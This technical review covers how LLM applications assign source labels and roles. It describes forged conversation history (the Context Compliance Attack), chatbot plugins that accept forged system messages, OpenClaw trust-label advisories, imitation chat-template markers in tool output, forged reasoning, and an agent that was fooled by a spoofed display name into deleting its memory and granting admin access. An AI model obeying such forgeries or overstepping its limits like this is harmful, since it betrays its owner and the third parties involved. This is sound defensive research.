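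RFC 8601, the 2019 internet standard for the Authentication-Results header, requires a mail server to delete any such header that is marked as coming from inside the trust boundary, unless it arrived directly from another trusted server. If the server added a correct header without deleting a forged one, the message would contain both, and a mail program might read the forged one. Deleting all Authentication-Results headers at the boundary would be simpler, but the recipient would lose results from outside services it trusts, and the deletion could invalidate a digital signature that covers the header.

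Web browsers protect a similar label on their requests. A hostile page can make a visitor's browser send a request to her bank, and the browser may attach the cookies that prove she is logged in. The Sec-Fetch-Site header lets the bank recognise such requests. The browser sets it to "same-origin", "same-site" or "cross-site", depending on how the page that caused the request relates to the bank's site. If the visitor started the request herself, for instance by typing an address, the browser sets it to "none". Scripts on the page can't change the value, because browsers don't let scripts set any header whose name begins with "Sec-". If the request passes through another site, the value stays "cross-site" even when the last step returns to the original site, much as the level in MITRE's policy only falls.

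The browser counts as trusted code here because it belongs to the victim, and the attacker controls only a page inside it. Someone who writes their own program can send any Sec-Fetch-Site value, but that program doesn't have the victim's cookies. At the help desk, the potential attacker is the customer, who controls her own browser, so the shop's server can't trust a source label from that browser.

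### Who set the label, whether it is true, and whether the text is safe

RFC 8601 also warns that a passed check doesn't make a message trustworthy, since spammers can correctly authenticate their own mail. A trusted source can carry hostile content in the same way, for example when a developer pastes text from a website into the standing instructions. A label set by trusted code can still be wrong, and a correct label can sit on a dangerous text. The help desk could produce each of these cases:

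| Case | Trusted code chose the label | Label matches where the text came from | Content is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The handler copies "system" from the record's "source" field | no | no | unknown |
| The handler copies "API" from the same field, and the claim is true | no | yes | unknown |
| A programming error labels every forum page "user interface" | yes | no | unknown |
| The handler labels a record "API", and its note contains an attack | yes | yes | no |

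The truthful "API" claim shows why ordinary testing can miss the fault, since a handler that copies the field labels every record correctly as long as all senders are honest. The programming error needs a different remedy. No outsider chose the false label, so the developer has to correct the program. The attack in the note shows why the application still has to scan text that it has labelled correctly. MITRE made a similar distinction when it defined integrity as adherence to a set code of behaviour, whether or not that code is a good one.

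### Whether origin is the right basis for authority

Even an accurate label may be a poor guide to what a text should be allowed to do. The communication channel is often too broad a category, because an owner may let people into a messaging channel without trusting all of them. Maloyan and Namiot therefore assign trust to each pair of person and device. Knowing the person isn't always enough either, since a customer may ask about her own order but has no right to approve her own refund.

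In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that an application must check who authorised an action separately from where its data came from. In their example, a maintenance guide tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a public internet record. Reading the file and updating the record are both routine, but the value is the server's secret credential, and permission to read it doesn't include permission to publish it. AGATE, a program that checks an agent's actions before they run, therefore requires every action to pass both tests.

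In this design, authority comes from the operator's settings and from approvals that the agent's host software reports. Each approval expires, allows a limited number of uses and covers one exact request, so changing the recipient requires a new approval. A claim in a document that someone has approved the action has no effect. Zhang and colleagues note that separating the operator from the user doesn't work when they are the same person, as with a personal assistant.

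Source labels should not be the only basis for authority, so the help desk should tie each refund to a staff member's approval of that amount for that customer. Trusted code must set the approval too, because an approval also changes privilege. If the application took the approval from an "approved" field in the order record, anyone who could write the record could approve a refund.

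## Failures reported in deployed software

Security researchers have found AI services, website chatbots, a personal agent and a programming framework in which an outsider's data could carry a trusted source label. In the simplest cases, the application takes the label from the client (the program on the user's side, such as a web page in a browser). In other cases, the outsider can't set the label, but the application's own code labels outside text as trusted.

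### Conversation history from the client

A model retains nothing between requests, so it has to receive the whole conversation again whenever the user adds a message. Russinovich and Salem (2025) explain in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* that many AI services rely on the client to send the conversation, because a service that stores no conversations is easier to run at scale. The service receives a list of messages with roles and treats the ones marked "assistant" as written by the model, although nothing in the request proves that they were.

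Their Context Compliance Attack exploits that assumption. The attacker raises a sensitive subject and then writes the model's answer. This fake answer says a little about the subject, offers to say more, and asks whether the user wants specific material that the model would normally refuse to give. The attacker then replies yes. The model receives a conversation in which it appears to have already agreed, and it continues from there. The attack only requires giving the role "assistant" to a message that the attacker wrote, whereas many earlier jailbreaks needed elaborate wording or a long computer search for the right characters.

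Russinovich and Salem, both of Microsoft, tried the attack on 18 models with 11 forbidden tasks. They made up to five attempts at each task, checked the outputs by hand, and counted the task as a success if any attempt worked. The attack failed on every task with the two Llama 2 models. It worked on all 11 with both Llama 3.1 models and on six with OpenAI's o1. Most successes came on the first attempt.

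All the models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may respond differently. The paper reports no runs without the forged answer, so the results don't show how much of the success came from the forgery. For example, one task was to write a rant about inflation full of swear words, which some models might have done without the forged answer.

Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, a post by Russinovich about the same work, says that Copilot and ChatGPT are not susceptible because they keep the conversation on their own servers. A ChatGPT user can type a fake answer, but the server stores it as part of her message, with the role "user". The post bases this claim on the products' design and reports no tests of either one. Open-weight models are especially exposed, since whoever runs one controls its entire input. For services behind an API, Russinovich and Salem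 recommend that the provider keep the history or sign it cryptographically. Microsoft adds that filters on input and output can still catch some attacks.

A developer who uses her own API key to send made-up assistant messages can get around only the model provider's safety rules. If a company's public chat forwards whatever history the visitor's browser sends, a visitor who makes up assistant messages could also get around the company's own instructions.

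### Chatbot plugins on public websites

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, looked for this fault in plugins that let website owners add a chatbot without programming it. They searched the WordPress plugin marketplace and got 116 results. They kept seven, excluding plugins that had fewer than 50 installations, used no LLM, didn't run in their test setup or failed other criteria. They then added ten commercial plugins that work on any website.

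Each plugin leaves a recognisable trace in a page's code. Kaya and colleagues searched for these traces in the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that covered 38.3 million domains, and found them on 10,417 websites. The same search of the April 2025 edition found them on 17,474.

Eight of the 17 plugins keep the conversation in the visitor's browser and send it back to the server with each new message. About 8,000 of the websites in the 2024 list used one of these eight. None of the eight checked that the returned history matched the real conversation. A visitor could therefore rewrite the chatbot's earlier answers in all eight, and could also add messages with the system role in seven. The model would treat such a message as further instructions from the developer.

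Kaya and colleagues visited 200 of the 8,000 sites with traces of a chatbot plugin and got answers from 125. At that rate, roughly 5,000 of the 8,000 sites had working chatbots.

The owners of these sites had little chance of noticing an attack. The plugins' dashboards showed the chatbot's original greeting even if an attacker had replaced it, and they left out all system messages, real or forged. One of the eight plugins, used on more than 130 sites, also contacted the model provider directly from the browser, which exposed the owner's secret API key to every visitor. Someone with that key can bypass the plugin and send the provider any message list.

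#### How much a forged role helps

Kaya and colleagues tested 300 randomly chosen live sites that used the most common plugin. They tried to make each chatbot reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%.

That comparison overstates the effect of the role alone. The forged messages told the model to print its instructions when asked, and the plain request had no such text, so the wording changed along with the role. The researchers also had no copies of the real system prompts. They counted a reply as a success if it contained at least three sentences that looked like part of a system prompt, so a reply containing an invented prompt could also count.

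Their laboratory experiments separate the two effects better, because the attack's instructions appeared in every condition and only the role changed. They built a sales chatbot for a maker of water bottles and ran it with 11 models. The attacker wanted the system prompt, or a piece of computer code that a sales chatbot has no reason to write, or a notification to the company's entire staff with the attacker's link in it. Each attack ran against three system prompts of increasing strictness. Only OpenAI's five models accepted forged messages in every role. Averaged over the three system prompts, the attacks on those five succeeded at these rates, with 150 runs behind each figure:

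| Attacker's aim | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | 58% | 31% | 4% |
| Write unrelated code | 61% | 25% | 0% |
| Send staff a malicious link | 43% | 25% | 1% |

Kaya and colleagues summarise the advantage of forging history as three- to eightfold, but that range doesn't describe all the experiments. Some attacks never succeeded from a user message, so their increase with forged history, to 61% in one case, can't be expressed as a multiple. Against Google's three Gemini models, the malicious notification succeeded in every run when it came in an ordinary user message. Forging a role gained the attacker nothing there, because the models' training to distrust users hadn't protected the tool.

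Stricter system prompts helped against only some attacks. For OpenAI's models, a prompt that explicitly prohibited coding cut the success rate of forged system messages in getting the models to code from 98% to 24%. But the notification attack succeeded more often under this prompt than under the most lenient one.

Forged assistant messages worked far better than user messages on OpenAI's models, which is surprising because Wallace and colleagues' version of the instruction hierarchy ranks the model's own outputs below user messages. This is probably because a model tends to continue in line with what it appears to have said already, which is also why the Context Compliance Attack works. A plugin that blocked only forged system messages would therefore still let attackers use forged assistant messages effectively.

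The APIs of Anthropic and Google accept only one system message, at the top of the conversation, so a plugin that passes on a forged system message usually gets an error. The APIs still accepted forged assistant messages, which raised the notification attack's success rate against Anthropic's models from 33–40% to 73–100%, depending on the system prompt.

#### What the plugin makers did

Kaya and colleagues reported the fault to the makers of all eight plugins in October 2024, and four replied within three days. The makers of the most common plugin moved its message handling to the server by December. The makers of the second most common kept its design because, they said, "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages", but it now logs a warning when it detects forged messages. The other six plugins still had the fault when the researchers published their paper. Together,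 the seven plugins without a fix appeared on about 5,700 sites in April 2025.

Two of the plugins each had more than ten public vulnerability records for ordinary web faults, such as SQL injection. People had evidently been examining the plugins' security, yet the unchecked history went unnoticed for nearly two years.

### Customer reviews in system messages

The same plugins have another fault, which checking the history would not have fixed. Fifteen of the 17 can copy text from the owner's website into the model's input so that the chatbot can answer questions about products. Their scrapers take all visible text, including customer reviews. Seven plugins then put the copied text into a system message. This is trust promotion, because the application gives every review it copies the developer's authority, even though a stranger can post one without changing a label or forging a request.

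Kaya and colleagues read the logs of requests to OpenAI to find which role the WordPress plugins gave copied text. They lacked logs for nearly all the commercial plugins, so they instructed a test chatbot to disclose its messages, asked it which role a passage had come from, and took the majority answer over five products. A model's description of its own input is weaker evidence than a log, although the method gave the right answer in their trials whenever the model complied.

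To see whether real shops were exposed, the researchers picked 100 e-commerce sites that used the most common plugin. Visitors could write reviews or comments on 41 of the sites, and 36 of those showed them on product pages. Without planting anything on the sites, the researchers asked the 36 chatbots about particular customers' complaints, and 13 gave details from the reviews. The true number may be higher, since they asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers.

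In the laboratory, the researchers put a hostile comment on a product page and passed it to the model in different ways. The comment told the chatbot to search the web for a competing brand and show the results. Under the least strict system prompt, this worked in 41% of runs when the plugin appended the text to the developer's instructions, and in 13% when it used the tool role. For some models, the result depended almost entirely on the role. OpenAI's o4-mini followed the comment in all ten runs when it was in the system prompt and in none when it had the tool role. The attacker used the same words in both cases and had no influence over the role.

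### Five advisories for OpenClaw

Maloyan and Namiot traced their health-check attack in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs continuously for its owner and can read messages, run commands and carry out scheduled jobs. Its central program, the gateway, collects events from these sources and arranges them for the model. Some reach the model as lines that begin with "System:", and OpenClaw distinguishes trusted system events from untrusted ones. Between April and June 2026, five public advisories described ways that less trusted data could get treatment it should not have had, in four cases by becoming a trusted system event.

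An advisory describes a fault and lists the affected versions. When the software's maintainers have confirmed and fixed it, the advisory is strong evidence that the fault existed. It doesn't show whether or how often anyone exploited the fault.

A wake hook is an address where another program with a valid credential can send the agent a message that prompts it to act. According to OSV's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026), an entry in a public database of software faults, the gateway put the content of these messages into the trusted system channel when it should have treated it as an untrusted event. The credential identified the program that sent the message, but that program might be passing on a stranger's words. For example, an email monitor could forward the subject line of a new email.

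**Background output.** OpenClaw can start a command, continue with other work and tell the agent when the command has finished. The command's output may include text from any source, such as a downloaded file, so the developers meant to downgrade these reports to a special type, "exec-event". OSV's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) describes how OpenClaw skipped the downgrade for commands that ran in the background on the local machine, so their output entered as a trusted system event and could influence the agent's later turns.

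**Hook names.** Eight days after OSV published those two advisories, GitLab's *GHSA-7g8c-cfr3-vqqr* (2026) listed another. When a hook started an agent, OpenClaw created a trusted event that included outside details such as the hook's name, so an attacker could put instructions in the name. The help desk would have the same fault if it inserted a name chosen by the sender into a notice such as "new record from [name]" and labelled the notice "system". According to Corgea's *Agent hook events could enqueue trusted system events from unsanitized external input*, the fix cleans up the names and also marks the events as untrusted. The second change matters because a cleaned-up name can still contain a persuasive sentence.

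In OpenClaw, an outside program can trigger a scheduled job, which runs in a separate agent session. OpenClaw then reports the job's output to the owner's main session. GitLab's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887* (2026) explains that the code omitted the setting "trusted: false" from this report, so the gateway presented the output as a trusted event. The omission would have done no harm if the gateway had treated a missing setting as untrusted. In the repaired version, according to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, the functions that deliver the output pass the setting along.

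**Execution events.** The owner can pair the gateway with nodes, which are other devices or programs that run commands for it. A node reports back when a command starts or ends. Pairing identifies the node, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-53816* (2026) describes how the gateway accepted such reports without enough proof that they belonged to a command it had authorised. A compromised node could report the result of a command that nobody had requested, and the gateway would handle the attacker's data as a real result. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55348* warns that this could open up capabilities that the node should not have provided.

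Public databases give each fault a severity score from 0 to 10, based on standard questions such as how the attacker gets access and how much damage results. The scores come from OSV, except the one for the scheduled-job fault, which GitLab assigned under an older version of the scoring system.

| Fault | First fixed version | Severity score | Access that the score assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake-hook payloads | 2026.4.8 | 8.5 (high) | local, with a low-privilege account |
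| Background output | 2026.4.8 | 7.3 (high) | local, with a low-privilege account and suitable conditions |
| Hook names | 2026.4.10 | 9.3 (critical) | over the network, no account |
| Scheduled-job output | 2026.4.20 | 5.3 (medium) | over the network, no account |
| Execution events | 2026.5.18 | 8.6 (high) | over the network, with high privileges |

The severity scores depend heavily on the access an attacker is assumed to have. OSV's *CVE-2026-43534* (2026) rates the hook-name fault as critical, assuming the attacker needs no account. Wake-hook payloads got a lower score even though the sender controls the whole message, not just a name. OSV's *CVE-2026-53816* (2026) assumes an attacker with high privileges for the execution events, which fits the need to control a paired node.

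One of the five has a public entry about exploitation. Its official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-53816*, includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none". CISA made the assessment on June 12, 2026, one day after the record appeared, so it can't rule out later attacks. Mislabelled text is also hard to spot afterwards, because the log records a stranger's text as a trusted system event.

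### Is a wrong label a serious fault?

OpenClaw's maintainers rated the scheduled-job fault as low severity. In their view, the wrong label can make a prompt injection more effective, but it doesn't directly bypass the gateway's authentication, the tool policy that sets which tools the agent may use, or the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent's programs can access.

This follows from how the maintainers define a security boundary. OpenClaw's *docs(security): clarify shared-agent trust boundaries* tells readers to assume that hostile text can manipulate the model, and it counts prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it crosses a boundary such as authentication, tool policy or sandboxing. The maintainers applied the same principle strictly to the flaw in OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), which concerns a check that should stop the model from changing the agent's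 saved configuration. Only the owner can reach the vulnerable function, but the maintainers kept the rating at "high" because the model is "not a trusted principal", meaning that its decisions don't count as the owner's. If a system's security never relies on the model's judgement, a label that only misleads the model doesn't cross a security boundary.

The argument is sound for an agent with narrow permissions. If the help desk's assistant could only look up orders, a forged system message might produce a rude or false answer, but no refund. Many agents have much wider permissions, though, and the tool policy often allows the action an attacker wants. When an owner lets her agent send email and delete files, neither the policy nor the sandbox can distinguish her requests to do so from a stranger's, so the source label may be the main way to tell them apart.

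The ratings also differ. The wake-hook fault gave outside text the same kind of trusted label, and its score is based on a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. GitLab's score for the scheduled jobs is based on only a low loss of integrity. None of the advisories reports how much more often a model obeys a trusted event than an untrusted one, so both scores rest on judgement. The plugin experiments suggest that the difference can be large, but they used other software and older models.

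### A display name taken for the owner

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with several OpenClaw agents and trying to break them. The agents had the wide permissions that weaken the maintainers' argument. They could run any command on their own isolated virtual machines, and no tool policy restricted them. They talked with people mainly on Discord, a chat service where every account has a permanent user ID and a display name that its holder can change.

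One researcher changed her display name to "Chris", the name of an agent's owner, and asked the agent for privileged actions. The agent refused in the channel where they had already been talking, because it detected that her user ID was not the owner's. She then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent had no record of the earlier conversation there, and it accepted her as the owner based on the name and her tone. It deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, changed its own name and gave her administrative access.

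The speaker's user ID was reliable and stayed the same in both channels, but no code compared it with the owner's. Instead, the model inferred who was speaking from a name the speaker had chosen. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, but note that this helps only on platforms that have such an ID.

Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The study didn't record every failed attempt, so it shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rate. After the two weeks, a researcher used the same method to report a false emergency, and the agent emailed a defamatory warning about a named person to its entire contact list.

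Another attack in the study used the agent's memory. An outsider persuaded an agent to write a set of rules with him. The agent saved a link to the rules in its memory file, but they were on a web page that the outsider could still edit. He later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in certain ways and a list of banned members. The agent then tried to get other agents to shut down, and it removed people from the Discord server. OpenClaw's security policy treats memory files as trusted. That may be reasonable for text that stays as the agent saved it, but here the outsider could change the rules without changing the memory file.

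### A reserved key in LangChain

A false label can also cause code to misidentify data, even when no model is involved. LangChain is a framework for building LLM applications, which often need to save data and load it again later. Serialization converts the data into a form that can be stored, and deserialization converts it back. LangChain's stored data can contain both its own objects and ordinary data, such as a customer's details. To tell them apart, LangChain marks its own objects with the reserved key "lc".

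Ordinary data can contain a key with the same name, so the code that saves data has to escape that key to keep the loading code from treating it as a real marker. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), two LangChain functions, dumps() and dumpd(), didn't escape such keys in free-form dictionaries (collections of named values). If a user's data had the same structure as a marked object, LangChain loaded it as one of its own objects.

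Suppose the help desk saves its conversations this way, including extra fields from the delivery company's order records. Someone who can add a field to a record could include the reserved key. The key would do no harm until the application next loaded the conversation.

OSV rates the fault 9.3, or critical, because an attacker without an account could use it to extract secrets. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, also lists a January 2026 assessment by the standards agency NIST. That assessment differs from OSV's only in assuming that the damage stays within the vulnerable software, which lowers the score to 8.2, or high. LangChain's developers fixed the fault in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. An application was at risk only if it saved free-form data from outsiders with these functions and loaded it again, and neither database includes an estimate of how many did.

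The reserved key has the same purpose as a chat template's special tokens or Amazon's input tags. But it is fixed and public, with no random suffix, so its security depends entirely on escaping.

### The cases by cause

The faults fall into five groups according to what gave the outsider's data its undeserved trust.

| Cause | Cases | What the outsider supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Client-set field | Context Compliance Attack, forged history in chatbot plugins, Discord display name | the role or name itself |
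| Trusted default | reviews in system messages, background output, scheduled-job output | only text |
| Authenticated sender taken for trusted author | wake-hook payloads, execution events | a message sent through an authenticated connection |
| Untrusted string inside a trusted message | hook names, the rules linked from an agent's memory | part of something the agent trusted as a whole |
| Unescaped reserved marker | LangChain's "lc" key | data that imitated the marker |

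Some of these failures fit more than one category. A compromised node has a valid connection and also chooses what kind of event to report, so the execution events could also count as a case of a client-set field. The hook-name fault required both an unsafe name and a careless default, so its fix had two parts.

With a client-set field or an unescaped marker, an outsider's data determines the label. Moving that decision into trusted code would have prevented the forged histories and the LangChain fault. It would not have prevented the failures with trusted defaults, where trusted code already set the label, but set it incorrectly. The plugins put every customer review into a system message regardless of its content, so the customer had no control over the label.

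Testers also have to look for the two kinds of fault differently. They can find a client-set field by changing it in a request and seeing whether the application accepts the change, as Kaya and colleagues did with the plugins. With a trusted default there is no field to change, so they have to follow each path that outside text can take and check the label at the end. OpenClaw's maintainers had corrected the labels of wake-hook messages and background output by April 9, 2026, but advisories followed for hook names on April 17 and scheduled jobs on April 25, each for a path that the earlier fixes had not covered.

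## Experiments with forged labels inside message text

When a chatbot plugin puts customer reviews into a system message, its developer can fix the fault by correcting the label. But suppose the help desk's code correctly labels the forum page on printer errors "web page", filters it at the strictest threshold and passes it to the model in a tool message. Someone can still add a passage to the page that looks like a new message from the customer, which is called role spoofing. The application's record stays correct, but the model may treat the passage as a message from the customer.

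### Forged markers in tool output

Chang and colleagues measured how often this happens with ChatInject. They took instructions that an attacker might hide in a tool's output and varied the wrapping. The plain version put an attention-grabbing sentence before the instruction. The forged version put that sentence between imitation markers for a system message, and the instruction between imitation markers for a user message. The researchers copied both sets from the target model's chat template.

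Someone who plants text on a web page can't persuade the model gradually over several turns, so Chang and colleagues also tried supplying the whole conversation in advance. They used GPT-4.1 to write seven-turn dialogues in which a user and an assistant come to agree that the attacker's request is a necessary part of the job. They put these dialogues in the tool output, with and without forged markers.

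The experiments used two benchmarks. InjecAgent gives an agent a poisoned tool result and checks whether it takes the attacker's action. AgentDojo runs complete tasks in settings such as a bank or a travel agency. The table shows the average attack success rates for six models with public chat templates.

| Text in the tool output | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in plain text | 15.1% | 5.2% |
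| Instruction with forged markers | 45.9% | 32.1% |
| Invented conversation in plain text | 7.7% | 20.0% |
| Invented conversation with forged markers | 52.3% | 39.0% |

On InjecAgent, the invented conversation worked less often than a plain instruction until it included the forged markers, so persuasion alone doesn't explain the increase. The effect also varied widely between models. GLM-4.5 never followed the plain instruction on InjecAgent but followed the forged version in 57.3% of cases, while Grok-2 went only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Grok-2's template has little more than a light separator between roles, and Chang and colleagues suspect that an imitation of it therefore carries little authority. Six models are too few to confirm this. If they are right, the clear markers that help a model follow its developer also make an attacker's forgeries more effective.

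The attack with forged labels often disrupted the user's own task, which might reveal it. On AgentDojo, Kimi-K2 completed 71.5% of users' tasks under the plain attack and 35.0% under the attack with forged labels.

Chang and colleagues also attacked three closed models, including GPT-4o, whose templates are secret. They used templates from other models and report that the attack still worked. In their tests of borrowed templates, the attack succeeded more often when the borrowed template was more similar to the target's own. The averages in the table exclude the closed models. All nine models are now more than a year old.

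### The same request from a real user and a forged one

An attack success rate can be low because the model noticed the request didn't come from the user, or because it would have refused anyone who asked. Edelman and colleagues separated these explanations by measuring how often newer models did the same task for a real user.

The experiment used more than 100 random pairs of tasks per model, drawn from AgentDojo's workspace tasks. In the control runs, the user asked for one task and, after the model finished it, asked for the attacker's task. In the attack runs, the user asked only for the first task, and the attacker's task appeared in a tool result after imitation markers.

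Claude Opus 4.8 did the attacker's task in 34.8% of runs when the real user asked for it and in 22.0% when the forged user did, so the forged user succeeded about 63% as often as the real one. The 22.0% rate alone overstates the model's resistance to forged labels, because the model also failed to do the task for the real user in nearly two-thirds of runs.

| Model | Ratio | Forged user | Real user |
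|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

The ratio above 100% for Opus 5 is within the margin of error, and Edelman and colleagues doubt that the model prefers forged users.

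The forgery imitated a series of messages rather than a single role name. It began with a fake answer from the model to the user's question, followed by a fake user message asking the model to repeat its tool call and then do the attacker's task. It ended with a fake tool call and result. The real marker that closed the tool message therefore seemed to close the fake result, and the whole stream looked like a well-formed conversation.

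The setup was permissive because it didn't escape the attacker's text, so line breaks and quotation marks reached the model intact. The attacker still couldn't produce real special tokens, since the tokenizer broke every imitation into ordinary ones. AgentDojo normally converts tool results to YAML, a text format for structured data, and escapes certain characters in the process. When the researchers restored that step, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was still 86.6%, but the attack no longer worked on Opus 5. When they switched the tool results to JSON and escaped quotation marks and line breaks, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Escaping protected only one model in one format, and a developer who changed the format would have lost that protection without warning. The researchers didn't run these stricter tests on the other four models.

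Edelman and colleagues also built a simpler test in which the user's and the attacker's tasks came from the same pool, such as adding a meeting to a calendar or forwarding an email. The attack succeeded in at least 98.5% of runs on each of five models and in 72.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On AgentDojo, Gemini had carried out the forged user's tasks almost as often as the real user's, so its partial resistance here doesn't seem to be a general trait.

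### Style as evidence of the source

These failures occur even though a model could find the true role of any passage by looking back to the last real special token. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models infer the role from how a text is written, and calls the resulting misjudgment role confusion.

The main attack by Ye and colleagues forges the model's own reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the chat template gives that reasoning a separate role. The researchers had another model write fake reasoning that imitated the target model's style and justified granting a harmful request. They then put the request and the fake reasoning in a user message. Across 313 harmful requests and six OpenAI models, the attack succeeded 60% of the time on average, while the bare requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded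 0–4% of the time.

Reasoning that allowed a drug recipe because the user was wearing a green shirt worked about as often as plausible reasoning (60% against 63%). A model that read this text as a user's argument should have treated it as suspicious. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models treated the text as their own finished reasoning and acted on it without checking it.

A model then rewrote each forgery to keep the argument but remove the phrases typical of the target's reasoning. The attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The text had the user role both times, so the label can't account for the difference. The rewrites may also have changed the meaning slightly, but small shifts in meaning are unlikely to explain such a large drop. This experiment tested reasoning forged in user messages, so it doesn't measure how much style matters when a web page imitates a user.

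#### Role probes

To examine that case, Ye and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's activations (the numbers the model computes for each token). They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool, then trained the probe to predict which markers surrounded a passage. Because the wording was the same under every role, the probe could learn only from the markers' effect on the activations.

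The researchers then applied the probes to text from 200 real chatbot conversations. When user messages had their correct markers, the probes for four open models gave the user role an average probability of 84% to nearly 100%. When the same messages were placed between tool markers, the user role still averaged 76–88%, and the tool role got at most 20%. The probes had learned to recognise markers, but on real conversations they responded more to the way people write than to the markers.

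This measure also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues placed a command to upload a secret file in a web page that an agent had been asked to summarise. They wrote 212 wrappers for the same command, some of which only stated that the following text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command had the lowest user probability and 70% of the time in the group where it had the highest. This is weaker evidence of a cause than the rewriting experiment, because a wrapper that raises the user probability might also make the command more convincing in some other way.

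The researchers did most of the detailed probing on one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, and didn't probe the largest commercial models. Their method also assumes that a role corresponds to a direction in the activations. Edelman and colleagues built a detector from similar probes. They consider probes trained on single messages an inconsistent tool for interpreting models, and they trained theirs on whole conversations.

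### Content and structure

Chang and colleagues raised attack success by adding markers to the same instruction, so style can't be the only cue. Edelman and colleagues therefore tested content and structure separately. They gave models a conversation and asked them whether the message containing a certain snippet was a tool result.

One test merged several real messages into one without any markers between them, so that only the content was misleading. A user's words might sit inside a tool result, for example. Another test isolated misleading structure by filling all messages with random web text and inserting imitation markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never wrong about the merged messages but failed on the imitation markers. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with misleading structure. A forgery that looks like a user message and also has the markers can exploit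 either weakness, which may be why the combined attack worked on every model tested. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they are a poor basis for ranking models.

Edelman and colleagues tested whether training a model against one kind of forgery protects it against the other. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B on misleading content and another on imitation markers, then tested both on forgeries left out of the training. The table shows how often each copy identified the source correctly.

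| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgery | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Training against misleading content did not protect the model against the markers an attacker would most likely use on it. But each copy learned perfectly to handle the kind of forgery it was trained on, so a developer who trained a model on both kinds might get much better results. Edelman and colleagues accept that such training could solve the problem they studied, but they expect new kinds of forgery to appear. The experiment tested how models answered a question about the source, but a model that answers correctly might still obey a forged request.

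They explain the gap with a small neural network. In simplified form, the network gives each role word in the stream, such as "user", the weight

w = r + ηf,

where r is 1 if a real special token comes before the word and 0 otherwise, f is 1 if an imitation comes before it and 0 otherwise, and η is a number from 0 to 1. The network then takes the latest role word with a high weight as the source. A safe network has η = 0 and ignores imitations. But if the training data contains no imitations, f is always 0, and every value of η gives the same answers. Training has no reason to move η towards 0.

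Training against misleading content pushes such a network to rely on role words instead of style, but it does not determine η. The researchers saw this in small networks trained on artificial conversations. After ordinary training, the networks resisted imitation markers but failed on misleading content. Further training against misleading content fixed that failure, but the networks began to follow imitation markers. Large models may learn differently, but the results for Qwen3.5-27B fit this explanation.

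### How convincing are imitation markers?

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found imitation markers much less effective than Edelman and colleagues did. They sent models the same characters in two forms. In one, each forged marker reached the model as a real special token, which can happen if the server's software doesn't prevent it. In the other, each marker arrived as several ordinary tokens. A third version had role names in plain words. The table shows attack success on the 400 InjecAgent cases in which the attacker wants a harmful action.

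| Model | Real special tokens | Same characters as ordinary tokens | Role names in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

Breaking a marker into ordinary tokens also makes the text longer, which could itself affect the model. As a control, Zhan and colleagues kept the real special tokens and added the same number of extra tokens elsewhere. This changed attack success by less than two percentage points. Compared with this control, breaking up the markers lowered success by 39 to 66 points on three of the four models, in tests of both harmful actions and data theft. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered success by 8 points for harmful actions and hardly at all for data theft.

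Style alone cannot explain these results. Both forms had the same words and style, yet one worked more than twice as often as the other on Llama-3.1. On Qwen3-8B, the imitations seem to work through the model's written reasoning. When the researchers suppressed that reasoning, the success rate with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the rate with real special tokens rose slightly.

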